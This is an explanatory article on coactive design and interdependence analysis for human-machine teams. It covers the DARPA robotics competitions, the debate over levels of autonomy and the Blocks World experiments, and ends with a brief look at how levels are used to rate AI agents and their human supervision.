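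On Fong's handheld computer, for example, the robot's questions appear on a screen, and the person has to notice them soon enough to answer. The original job did not require this capacity, and a person who is busy with something else may lack it. The designer needs to add a row for it to the table, with its own colours, and may conclude that the device should also make a sound. But a sound could interrupt the person at a bad moment, and that would have to go into the table as well.

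If the relationship is sound but the mechanism is poor, the designer can go back to selection and choose another mechanism. Once the teamwork in the design is acceptable, the designer still has to run ordinary usability and performance tests.

### Picking up a hose

Johnson and colleagues used the method at full scale in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 software competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas, and one of its tasks was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on the valve. The operators worked remotely and could see only what their displays showed. DARPA also imposed a delay of at least half a second on the connection.

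The table below puts part of their analysis of picking up the hose into words.

| Required capacity | Robot | Operator | What the team decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the hose | Cannot do it | Finds it easy, given video | Have the operator show the robot where the hose is |
| Carry out the footsteps | Can do it | Can contribute little because of the delay | Put a lot of work into making the robot's walking reliable |
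| Position the hand for the grasp | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Let either of them do it, with help from the other |
| Verify the grasp | Cannot do it | Can do it, given a view that the hand does not block | Let the operator look at the scene from any angle |

The footsteps were a single point of failure. A person who sees a stumble half a second late can do little about the robot's balance, so the team had to improve the walking software. A person could recognize the hose, however. The engineers could have written a program to do this, but they expected it to be less reliable than a person, and they had only nine months to prepare for the whole competition.

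Positioning the hand was rated yellow for both the robot and the operator, as performers and as supporters. If the robot misplaced its hand, the operator could try to position it instead. The operator could also give the robot a better estimate of where the hose was, and the software could make the robot's arm easier for the operator to control.

The operator's rating for recognizing the hose depended on the state of the software. A remote operator cannot see a hose without a display, and Johnson and colleagues drew up this version of the table after they had a basic video interface. Before that, they would have rated the operator red. They say that the table "needs to evolve with the design", so designers have to keep updating it, and an old copy can mislead anyone who relies on it.

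Several of the team's mechanisms served more than one requirement. The operator showed the robot where the hose was by dragging a virtual hose over the real one in a three-dimensional model of the scene. The robot could then use the virtual hose's position to plan its steps. The model also moved with the robot's estimate of its own location. If that estimate was wrong, the virtual hose drifted away from the hose in the video, so the operator could see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back.

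Controlling the arm was harder, because it had six joints and could not reach every position. The team added a virtual arm that the operator could drag to where the hand should go. Before the real arm moved, the display showed how its joints would bend, and the virtual arm turned from green to red if the robot could not reach the position. This let the operator predict the result of a command before giving it. The team also kept the more laborious joint-by-joint control, which the operator seldom used but needed in some competition runs.

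Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented all of these mechanisms without coactive design. They claim only that the method gives designers a repeatable procedure and criteria for judging the result.

### The script that shut the operator out

The team also tried and failed to automate grasping and lifting the hose with a script, a recording of the actions from a successful attempt that the robot could play back. The operator could not take part while a script was playing.

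The script often failed because the robot could not verify its own grasp, and the operator, who could, no longer had the chance. If the hand missed the hose, the robot still went on to the lifting step.

The engineers then let the operator play the script one step at a time, and added visuals that showed the next movement before the robot made it. This restored observability and predictability, and the operator could check the grasp before the robot lifted its arm. But if the hand was in the wrong place, the operator could only abort the attempt and make a new script, which happened repeatedly because the robot did not position its hand reliably.

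In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip the next action. This added the missing directability and let the operator and the robot carry out the script together. In the competition, the operator intervened in about half of the scripts.

Johnson and colleagues point out that the cause of the trouble was visible in the table, which showed that the robot could not verify its grasp and was unreliable at positioning its hand. The table also showed what to add. People who knew the method well still built the script, perhaps because a designer has to go back to the table just when a promising shortcut makes that feel unnecessary. They gave the script up only after what they call "many frustrating failures".

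### Paths and graphs

With the 2014 table, designers have to work out for themselves how the rows fit together. In papers from 2017 and 2018, researchers at IHMC added workflow paths to the table. These are lines that run from one capacity to the next through the party that provides each one. In the hose task, the line would fork at positioning the hand, because either the robot or the operator could do it. At the footsteps, every line would pass through the robot. The paths show designers how many ways the team can finish the job and where all of those ways depend on the same party.

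Paths on a page are still fixed before the work begins, but a team may lose a member or change its plan halfway through. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), also from IHMC, addresses this by turning the analysis into a joint activity graph, which software can use during the work. The graph breaks an activity into smaller activities, as the left side of the table does. It also records what information each activity needs, what it produces, how information passes between activities and how their results combine.

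In a game of capture the flag, for example, finding the flag might produce a location that is needed to fetch it. A program can infer from the graph that whoever will fetch the flag should get the location as soon as another player finds it. The graph can also record that only one scout has to succeed, so the others can do something else once the flag is found.

The graph leaves out who is on the team and what strategy they are following. A separate program, the JAG Engine, handles these during the work, including who takes which task and who needs to be told what. The IHMC researchers demonstrated the approach in capture the flag with mixed teams of drones and ground vehicles, which used the graph to adapt to changes in the game and in the team. This partly solves the problem of tables that go out of date quickly. But people still have to write the graph, and the agents cannot choose an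 option that its designers left out.

### Willingness and permission

A nurse who has to wait for a doctor's signature would be green in the 2014 table, because the colours show capacity but not permission. The table also can't show that a person could do a task but would rather not.

*Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) adds both. For each task, the designer considers three possibilities: the person does it alone, the machine does it alone, or they do it together. For each, the designer answers yes or no to whether the parties can do it, whether they will do it, and whether outside factors such as rules and resources allow it. A single "no" rules the possibility out. Johnson and Bradshaw had already added trust to the table in 2021, but Centeio Jorge and colleagues object that Johnson and Bradshaw considered trust only in the performer and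 did not divide it into parts that a designer could assess.

One example of the new table covers a person and a kitchen robot making fries. The robot is not allowed to hold a knife, so only the person can chop the potatoes. The person is afraid of hot oil and does not know how to fry, so the robot does the frying alone. The person is unwilling to peel potatoes alone but would do it with the robot. A table that recorded only ability would show that the person can peel potatoes but would omit their unwillingness to do it alone.

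An early version of the table required 24 answers for every task. Four researchers who tried it in pairs found it overwhelming, so Centeio Jorge and colleagues cut the number to nine by no longer asking separately about support. The new table assumes that if the person and the machine can do a task together, either can support the other. This makes it quicker to fill in, but removes a distinction that was central to the original. For instance, a person who can help to steer a robot may not be able to help it balance. Because the only answers are yes and no, the designer also cannot record that a machine is right most of the time, and some participants in a later trial wanted a finer scale.

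That trial was a focus group of two firefighters and three researchers, who had twenty minutes to analyze a search for people in a burning building. In the scenario, human firefighters could not enter the building, but a robot could, either driving itself or under remote control. The group had trouble classifying remote driving. One participant considered it joint work, and another thought it sounded more like human support. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest splitting the task into deciding where to go, which either party can do, and physically moving, which only the robot can do.

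The participants agreed on a final table, and four of the five thought the method would help with planning. They also complained that the answers changed with the situation and that the table didn't help them choose between two feasible arrangements. Centeio Jorge and colleagues had considered adding estimates of workload and time, but dropped the idea because such figures, for example how much work it is for a person to chop ten potatoes, are hard to obtain. Nine people are too few to show how other designers would fare, but the uncertainty over remote control is worth taking seriously because it arose with one person and one robot, the simplest team the method covers.

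### Systems engineering and weapons

Other researchers have added the original table to the procedures that large engineering projects already use. *Coactive Design in Systems Engineering* (Tai, 2021) includes it in a design process for search-and-rescue teams. In a capstone project at the Naval Postgraduate School, Drake (2022) used interdependence analysis alongside computer modelling to study a reconnaissance and strike mission involving a crewed aircraft, a drone launched from it and a ground control station. Both are design studies, so they are evidence that engineers can use the table in larger projects, but not that it leads to better machines.

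Nagy and Miller instead want to use the table to review the safety of weapons with machine-learning components. The US Navy requires a detailed check of the code for any software function it considers critical to safety. Such a check is impractical for a machine-learning component, because its behavior comes partly from training data and reading the code does not reveal how it reaches its results. But a function counts as less critical if a person can intervene, so Nagy and Miller use the table to look for places where a person could monitor or overrule the component.

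Nagy and Miller use a harmless example, a truck that drops off two robots to deliver packages. They divide the job into 15 capacities, record which component of the robot provides each one, and note how a person could observe, predict or direct it through a screen. Because the robots always make the delivery, Nagy and Miller consider only one arrangement, with the robot as performer. When the robot uses a camera to identify the customer, for instance, the user can check the picture before the robot hands over the package. They also have the reviewer ask whether the component could give bad recommendations, whether the user could misuse or misunderstand it, and whether an enemy could tamper with it.

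This use of the table carries a risk that the original did not. Johnson and colleagues wanted help that would make a team work better, and they would have noticed in testing if the help was no good. A reviewer looking for a reason to lower a safety rating may be satisfied when the table contains a supporter and an override button, even if the person would not know when to press it. Nagy and Miller recognize this risk and write that final approval is "meaningless" unless the user has good reason to trust how the algorithm handles problems such as missing data. They want designers to choose the algorithm and the screen together so that users get the information they need.

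They write that the analysis does not completely solve the problem of evaluating such weapons. But they suggest that the Navy consider requiring an interdependence analysis with every system that developers submit for certification, because it shows where developers have given people no way to observe or direct a component. In the row for identifying the customer, they write that a human check may not be feasible in other systems, and that the reviewers may then have to accept the risk.

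## The argument against assigning levels of autonomy

An interdependence analysis table can have dozens of cells, while a level of autonomy is a single number, so a designer might ask why the number is not enough.

Johnson and colleagues answered in 2011, and Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich made the case again in a 2018 journal debate. They argue that a level describes only who does what, and that the person and the machine work jointly at every level between fully manual and fully automatic. Joint work depends on what each party can see, foresee and correct in the other's activity, which the level does not specify. A designer who has chosen a level therefore still has to build and test the system to find out whether the choice was good.

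### Who does what

Johnson and colleagues examined what a level describes by taking level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale and adding the reporting step from level 8. In the combined sequence, the person asks the computer for options and then asks it to select one. The computer selects an option, tells the person in time to be stopped, acts, and reports what it did if asked.

"Autonomy" has two everyday meanings. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to work without help, which a robot vacuum cleaner has. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, which the Mars rover lacked because NASA engineers controlled it tightly. The level 6 machine is fully self-sufficient because it does all of the task work, but it is not at all self-directed because it acts only at the person's request. Its rating of about half autonomous doesn't show either fact.

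The order of the levels is also doubtful. A machine that only finds options ranks lower on the scale than one that chooses between them, but it can still make most of a decision. For example, the shopkeeper's program does this if it lists three suppliers and leaves out twenty others that the shopkeeper has no other way to learn about.

A machine's level of autonomy also depends on how its task is defined. In the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, a car that completed the set course was fully autonomous at that task, but it could not have gone to the store for groceries. Other cars failed the challenge because they could follow a road but not cope with traffic, yet they too were fully autonomous if the task was to follow an empty road.

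Supporters of levels have an answer to much of this. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a machine's work into four stages (gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level. A designer could then record that a hospital system diagnoses patients entirely by itself but leaves treatment to a doctor. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) still defends this scheme and argues that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others would make it more useful in design.

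Johnson and colleagues object that dividing automation into four stages only emphasizes how much the functions differ, and leaves out how the parties depend on each other. Christopher Miller, in a reply from the 2018 debate, doubts that the stages are even an adequate description. His example is an ordinary e-mail filter, which might delete obvious junk without asking, set doubtful messages aside for the user to check, and adjust its rules when the user corrects it. Miller argues that a single level misrepresents what the filter does, whether an analyst applies it to the whole system or to one stage of one component. He accepts simplification, but thinks researchers must first understand human-automation interaction well enough to know which details they can safely drop.

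The objection that one number covers too much does not apply to the four-stage scheme. But the scheme still describes how the work is divided, so the starting point of Johnson and his colleagues' argument holds.

### Joint work at the intermediate levels

At level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The person must therefore watch and judge the computer's plan while the computer prepares to act, and must have some way to stop it. Yet the table includes no function for stopping. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this omission comes from treating the work as a series of separate steps, each belonging to one party, when most teamwork involves the parties working at the same time.

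A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, made a related complaint in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It argued that levels draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It also objected to the suggestion that engineers can design a vehicle to operate at one level for an entire mission, since the best division of work may change several times during it.

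As the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) reported, the Board still wanted the military to use autonomy "more aggressively", and it used the word to mean automating a particular function within programmed limits. In place of levels, it proposed a framework with three facets, which Bornstein (2015) later presented to the defense industry in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. One facet is the scope of control at each echelon, since a pilot and a mission commander need different things from the same drone. The Board's report also prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to list the field's misconceptions in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. One of these is the belief that levels are a sound scientific basis for planning new systems.

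The weak point in this part of the argument is the word "joint". A program at level 7 might reorder stock every night and send a report that the shopkeeper glances at once a week. The two hardly interact, so comparing them to musicians playing a duet seems a stretch. Johnson and his colleagues can reply that the shopkeeper still relies on the report to catch a mistaken order, which is a soft dependency. But if even that counts as joint work, the claim is true of nearly every machine, including one at level 10, where somebody still has to unpack the boxes. The claim is then hard to dispute but not very informative, and for an arrangement as loose as the shop's, a full interdependence analysis might not be worth the effort.

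### What the level leaves open

A designer still has a lot to decide after choosing a level of autonomy. Suppose, for example, that Atlas, the simulated robot from the hose task, has to walk across uneven ground. The designer chooses level 5, so the robot plans its steps and walks if the operator approves. Both invented designs below fit that description.

| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
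| What the operator sees | A message that a plan is ready | Each planned footstep, drawn on a model of the ground |
| What the operator can foresee | That the robot will walk to the hose | Where each foot will land, and which step is close to a loose rock |
| What the operator can correct | Nothing except by rejecting the whole plan | Any single step, by dragging it somewhere else |

In the first design, the operator's approval is nearly worthless because the operator has nothing to base it on. If the robot falls, the operator can reject the next plan but can't improve it. In the second, the operator can use knowledge that the robot lacks, such as that the rock is loose. Both designs have the same level of autonomy, so the level can't explain the difference.

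Johnson and colleagues made a similar point by working out what the person and the computer would need from each other at their reworked level 6. Before approving an action, the person needs to know the reasons behind the computer's choice and how confident it is. The computer needs to know the person's preferences and any constraints on the work. Someone also has to decide what the final report should contain, when the computer should send it and to whom.

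However, the levels do include crude requirements for observability and directability. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in whether the computer always informs the person, informs the person on request or decides for itself whether to do so. Levels 5 and 6 let the person approve or veto an action. But a level at most provides for a report or a veto, without specifying what the report must contain or how much time and knowledge a person needs to use the veto well. This criticism is weaker than the claim that levels omit these requirements altogether, but it is enough for Johnson and his colleagues' purposes, since both footstep designs provide for approval and only one makes it meaningful.

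### Guidance before building

Johnson and colleagues conclude that levels of autonomy work only as labels. Designers who rely on them have to build and try each system before they can compare the results.

They believe that considering interdependence gives designers more warning of problems, and they return to level 6 for an example. Suppose the computer went straight from finding options to selecting one, without waiting for the person's request. This is a modest increase in autonomy on the scale, but designers can't tell from the number whether it is an improvement. If they analyze what each party needs, they can see in advance that the person would no longer see the options or be able to influence the computer at that point.

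Thomas Sheridan, who co-invented the scale, wrote a reply to the 2018 debate that counts against both sides. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as doubting that dividing functions between people and machines can ever become a science. He expected the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". If he is right, every method leaves designers to build and test, so it is unfair to fault levels for doing so. The grasping script gives his view some support, because it failed even though its designers already had an interdependence analysis table. But the table showed them the cause of the failures, which a level would not have done. The fair comparison is how much warning each method gives, and the table gives more than a level does.

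### The evidence that levels predict performance

Experiments more directly challenge the claim that levels offer no guidance. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at one of the four stages, or if it also took over later stages. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how well this ranking matched people's results, on a scale from −1 (the opposite order) to 1 (the same order).

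For routine work, the average was 0.51, so people generally did better with more automation. When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34, so those who had relied on more automation generally did worse. People with more automation also tended to be less aware of what was going on (−0.29). Wickens and others call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

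The trade-off appeared to be sharpest where a machine chose actions rather than only analyzing information. Six experiments included such machines, and their average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure is large, but it comes from only two of the six, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown.

Onnasch and her colleagues concluded from these results that designers should keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where they may have to take over. Designers can follow that advice before building anything, so Johnson and his colleagues went too far in claiming that levels offer designers no assistance.

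It is less clear that the advice holds for skilled people in real jobs. In their reply in the 2018 debate, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In one of those four, the participants were military personnel working outside their specialty. The four experiments show no consistent pattern. Airline pilots did better in routine work with more automation, the military personnel did worse, and air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure.

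They also reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Crews of professional operators worked in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with a computer system that helped them carry out test procedures. The system had a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and it improved their awareness of the situation, as measured by the researchers.

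Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the experiment did not test what happens when the automation fails. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the system that helped the operators kept working. Such a system could easily make people better at dealing with a broken valve. On the awareness questionnaire, the operators had to identify which readings were important, but not what the readings were. They reported feeling more out of the loop as the automation increased.

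Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their skepticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They later argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, since real automation often goes wrong while working as designed, for example when a faulty sensor feeds it bad data.

The point about the valve is sound, so the nuclear study does not refute the lumberjack effect. But evidence from experienced operators is still lacking. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis had few studies of such operators to draw on, and they consider the question open for complex work.

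Even if the effect turns out to be general, it covers only part of what a designer has to decide. It gives the designer reason to expect trouble when the robot chooses the footsteps and then fails, but it doesn't help in deciding what the operator should see on the screen. Mica Endsley, who has studied operators' awareness for decades, makes the same division in her own model. In *From Here to Autonomy* she describes a conundrum in which people become less able to take over from automation as it grows more reliable. In the slides of *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, the level of autonomy is one of several choices a designer makes, along with which functions to automate and when. A designer can accept this use of levels and still need an interdependence analysis for the other choices.

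### Other uses for a level

David Kaber, whose article opened the 2018 debate, accepted many of the criticisms but wanted to keep levels. He proposed more detailed ones that would describe how people respond to each level. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he argued that levels are convenient and that researchers should not discard the best tool they can offer designers before they have a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning reject this as an excuse for keeping a theory that predicts badly. They also warn critics of levels that a theory built entirely on teamwork could narrow designers' thinking just as levels have.

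In later slides titled *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) recommends using levels of autonomy for the first sketch of a system, when engineers are working out which divisions of labour are feasible, and coactive design for detailed design, testing and operation. This is sensible if the first sketch is easy to change. Otherwise, the designers may rule out the best forms of joint work before anyone analyzes them.

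Much of the debate confuses the claim that levels are a poor tool for designing a system with the broader claim that they are useless for anything, including describing systems, regulating them and measuring trends. The arguments about footsteps and vetoes support the claim about design but leave the broader one open. Whether levels are useful for some other purpose depends on evidence about that purpose.

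The evidence on whether levels are useful for describing automation is mixed. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report on several airlines that had written levels of automation into their policies for pilots. With experience, the airlines found that the levels assumed a simple ranking that did not exist. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations, and no combination is plainly higher than another. The airlines then let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. In oil drilling, a technical group considered levels at five or six meetings. A speaker at a 2014 workshop then asked whether anyone there found them useful, and nobody did.

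The best-known levels in regulation are the six that the engineering society SAE defines for cars, from no automation to full automation. They help drivers, courts and insurers tell whether a driver must keep watching the road. But Jamieson and Skraaning note that the 2016 version excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which people already use and which intervene in the control of the car. Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) argue in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* that the levels were meant to provide engineering clarity and now benefit the developers of the technology far more than the public. This is a serious criticism of levels in public policy, but it concerns who gains from them, so someone could accept it without agreeing with Johnson and his colleagues about design.

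In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and her colleagues could use levels to rank two systems only if one was at least as automated as the other at every stage. If one system did more of the analysis and the other more of the acting, they could not tell which was more automated. None of their 18 experiments included such a pair, but an organization that compares very different kinds of work could easily encounter one.

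### New levels for AI agents

Despite these criticisms, researchers are drawing up new levels for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five, named after the role of the user. At the lowest level the user is an operator, who directs the agent's work. At higher levels the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver, and finally an observer. Feng and colleagues treat the level as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. They suggest that the levels could be used in regulation, with an outside body certifying agents at a given level.

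They name the levels after what the user does, which avoids the old complaint that a scale describes only the computer, and they discuss how users can exercise control at each level. But the name of a role does not specify the details, just as level 5 did not for the robot. Suppose an agent asks a programmer to approve deleting some old files that a colleague's program used that morning. The programmer is an approver either way, but has a real chance of preventing the mistake only if the programmer can see that the files were used, as well as the command.

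Anthropic uses levels to measure change over time. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it published an index that rates its AI research and development work by how much of it Claude does. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

The index is informative about the trend even if the exact percentage is uncertain. A rise that large in six months suggests that people at the company are moving quickly from doing the work to supervising it, and that methods of supervision that were adequate in February may no longer be. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. If the models tend to overrate or underrate Claude's part in the work, the percentage will be too high or too low.

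The rating does not cover how the supervision works. Claude could be rated as leading two projects, even if a researcher reads the intermediate results and changes the plan in one but sees only the final summary in the other. The percentage also does not show which other projects rely on the work, or how far a mistake would spread before somebody noticed. If supervisors began to approve results without reading them, the index might not change, because Claude would still be leading the work. To judge the quality of the supervision, Anthropic would need other records, such as how often supervisors find errors, how quickly they find them, and whether they can still correct them by then.

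## Experimental and field evidence for coactive design

Johnson and colleagues claim that giving a machine more autonomy will eventually make a team perform worse if the machine's designers neglect how the team members rely on each other. The evidence for this comes mainly from a computer game that students played with a software agent. They also claim that designing for interdependence makes a team perform better, based mainly on robotics competitions in which the method's own designers took part.

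### A game with a flawless partner

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment with a game called Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent each controlled a figure that moved among nine rooms containing coloured blocks. Together they had to bring blocks of certain colours to a drop zone in a set order. The players could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room it was in.

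People sometimes trust a machine that is not up to its job. To try to rule this out, the researchers made the agent flawless, so that it carried out every command efficiently and remembered everything it had seen. People also sometimes use a capable machine for less than it can do, so in each condition the researchers allowed only the highest-level commands that the agent could handle. The agent also searched the rooms the way most human players did, so that its partners would find it easy to understand.

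However, the agent told its partner only that it had finished an assigned task. It did not report where it had seen a colour or which block it was about to fetch.

| Condition | What the person told the agent to do | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each basic action, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Several actions at once, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
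| 3 | Find a colour, or deliver it | Which room to search |
| 4 | Achieve the goal | Everything, including which block to look for or deliver next |

The researchers ranked these conditions partly by Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation, which they had criticized a year earlier. The scale was of little use for separating condition 1 from condition 2, where the agent combined actions but made no new decisions, so they also used neglect tolerance, which is how long a person can leave a machine alone before it stops being productive.

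Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology practised until they were proficient, then played once in each condition. The researchers expected that as the agent's autonomy increased, managing it would take less work but opacity would rise, meaning that the students would find it harder to keep track of what the agent was doing and why. They predicted that the added opacity would at some point cancel out the saved work, so the most autonomous agent would not make the best team.

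As predicted, the agent became less demanding to work with and more opaque as its autonomy increased. The students ranked the four conditions by how demanding the agent was, and by how aware they were of what it was doing and would do next. Both changes were statistically significant, with test values of 34.2 for workload and 49.7 for opacity against a threshold of 7.8. The students also gave fewer commands as the agent became more autonomous.

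The evidence for the prediction about performance was weaker. Average completion times fell as autonomy increased, up to a point, and then rose. But these differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20): differences at least this large would occur about one time in five even if autonomy had no effect on speed. Completion times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run. The researchers think this variation hid the effect of mistakes, which typically wasted perhaps 30 seconds each.

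Johnson and colleagues add that the most autonomous condition was not the fastest for 83% of the students (20 of 24). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if all four conditions were equally fast, any given one would fail to be the fastest for about 75% of students. Chance alone would then produce a result of 20 or more about a quarter of the time.

### Errors and preferences

The errors show poor coordination more clearly. In condition 4, the agent blocked its partner from entering a room far more often than in any other condition. The two players also wasted effort carrying blocks of the same colour, when the team needed each colour only once. This happened almost entirely in condition 4, the only condition in which the agent could choose a colour for itself.

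The students lost ten blocks, by dropping them in the hallway or delivering them in the wrong order. Five were lost in condition 4 and three in condition 1. The researchers attribute the losses in condition 4 to opacity and those in condition 1 to workload. This is plausible, but ten blocks are too few to support much of a conclusion.

The agent spent much less time idle as its autonomy increased, but the teams entered about the same number of rooms and delivered about the same number of blocks in every condition. Greater autonomy also made no clear difference to how soon the teams finished, so judging the agent only by how busy it was would have been misleading.

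Most of the students preferred condition 3, in which they decided what to look for and the agent decided where to look. Fifteen of the 24 thought this team performed best, and only four chose the team with the fully autonomous agent. Condition 3 also ranked significantly higher when the students ranked the agents by how much they would like to play with them again. They called its agent "predictable" and "automatic, but still have control". One student called it the cleverest, although the agent in condition 4 could do more.

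The experiment therefore supports part of the first claim. A flawless agent can become harder to follow as it makes more decisions, and people may prefer a less autonomous partner even though it gives them more work. The experiment does not show that the extra autonomy made the teams slower.

The experiment also did not test how much it would have helped to make the agent more observable. The researchers deliberately left out all support for interdependence except the completion reports, so no condition included a fully autonomous agent that announced what it was about to do, such as fetching the red block. Such messages might have prevented most of the duplicated work and made condition 4 the best of the four. The results are therefore evidence about an agent that did not announce its plans, rather than about autonomy in general.

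The game may understate the value of observability because the agent never made a mistake, so the students had nothing to gain from checking its work. If the agent had made mistakes, opacity would also have prevented the students from catching them.

### What people tell each other

In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues report a second experiment with the same game, which gives some idea of what an agent might say if it communicated more. Twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. The researchers varied how much the players depended on each other by making the required order of colours simpler or more complicated.

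The game has only two basic tasks, finding blocks and delivering them, but the players talked about many different things. About 60% of their communication was about where colours were and what progress they had made, such as having just picked up a block. These messages reflect soft dependencies, since a team could finish the game without them.

The players' messages also changed with the task. When the order was simple, they mostly told each other where blocks were and who should do what, but progress updates became the most common kind of message when it was complicated. This makes sense because a player holding a blue block that must follow a red one needs to know whether the red one has arrived.

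The study was small, and Johnson and colleagues do not report whether teams that exchanged more of this information finished sooner. It shows that people choose to manage soft dependencies when they can, but not that doing so improves results. A designer could still try the kinds of messages these teams exchanged. The agent in the first experiment sent its partner neither block locations nor progress updates.

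### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

The Virtual Robotics Challenge provides evidence from a harder task. The IHMC team used an interdependence analysis table to design its operator interface for the competition, for which 26 teams from eight countries qualified. Each team had five attempts at each of three tasks: walking over difficult ground, the hose task and driving a car. Teams had 30 minutes for each attempt and could score up to four points.

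IHMC won with 52 of the 60 possible points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology third with 34. The robots of the top two teams both fell 12 times, so avoiding falls does not explain IHMC's lead over the runner-up. Johnson and colleagues attribute the result largely to resilience, meaning that the operator and the robot had several ways to do each thing and could try another when one failed.

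In the five hose runs, the team used an average of ten scripts per run, and half of the 50 scripts ran without any intervention. On average, the operator paused the scripts nine times per run to check what the robot was doing, and corrected seven of its actions. Eight scripts still did not do what they were meant to do, but the team recovered each time by trying again, making adjustments or using another method.

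The operator depended heavily on the displays, changing the viewing angle in the three-dimensional model an average of 34 times per run. The operator also had to realign the virtual objects with the real ones 34 times after first placing them. Johnson and colleagues write that these misalignments, if left uncorrected, could have caused a mistake or even made the team fail the task.

The operator gave 99% of arm commands with the virtual arm and only 1% by moving individual joints. But the team would have failed three of the five runs without joint control. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control would probably have removed joint control.

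In one of the driving runs, the car went off the road on a sharp turn and had to back up to avoid a building. The robot's automatic routine for shifting into reverse failed because the jolt had moved the robot out of position. The operator could see why it failed and used a different set of controls to put the car in reverse.

DARPA had limited how much data teams could send in order to encourage autonomous solutions. IHMC chose to use more of this allowance for communication between the operator and the robot. This left it only slightly behind the runner-up on DARPA's score for unused command allowance, with 95 against 99.

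### The Trials and the Finals

The later stages used a real Atlas robot. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's final project report, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), describes second-place finishes in the 2013 Trials and the 2015 Finals.

The Trials consisted of eight separate tasks, such as opening doors, closing valves and cutting a hole in a wall. IHMC won awards for the best performance in two of them. It skipped the driving task to save time and scored nothing on the ladder task, which it had never practised.

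In the Finals, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks in a row. On the first day, IHMC's robot completed seven and fell twice. It first fell on a pile of cinder blocks, when the crew did not realize that a long step down required different walking settings. It fell again on the stairs, where the crew was short of time and the software had a bug. On the second day, the crew worked more slowly and completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds.

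Only one of the four crew members controlled the robot. A co-pilot read from a checklist that the team had compiled from its mistakes in practice, and the other two planned the order of the work. IHMC reports that its data on the co-pilot showed a second person could prevent many failures. This is a soft dependency like that in an aircraft cockpit, but it is between two people, so it is little evidence about the design of the robot.

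### Other explanations for the results

The IHMC team's one first place and two second places are good evidence that coactive design is practical. It is harder to judge how much the method contributed to these results, because the team also differed from its rivals in other ways.

One difference was the walking software of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). In the virtual competition, IHMC scored 20 of 20 points for walking, 19 of 20 for the hose and 13 of 20 for driving. It credits its perfect walking score to its walking algorithm, many hours of practice and a display that coloured risky footsteps. Of these, only the display is a clear example of support for interdependence. The interdependence analysis table did help the team decide that walking deserved so much effort, but a team without it could have made the same decision.

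Another difference was training. IHMC let anyone on the team try out as an operator, but candidates had to complete their task with full points repeatedly and requalify whenever the software changed. The team built extra practice courses with steeper hills and stickier mud, and gave each operator only one kind of task. IHMC describes the competition as partly "a sporting event". Good operators and good displays may each have contributed a great deal, but the final scores don't show how much each contributed.

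The team's programs could also fail and restart without bringing down the robot, which the final report describes as "a major reason" for the team's success. This is ordinary software engineering, and a team might do it just as well without using coactive design.

In *RT4T*, Johnson and colleagues explain why final results alone provide little information about causes. They imagine two robots that each finish a course in five minutes. If one has twice the top speed of the other, it must have wasted its advantage, perhaps by choosing bad routes. They therefore recommend measuring a team's potential before the work starts and how it adapts during the work, as well as the result. By this standard, the figures on corrected scripts and joint control are better evidence for the method than the competition scores, because they show how the operator and the robot recovered from trouble.

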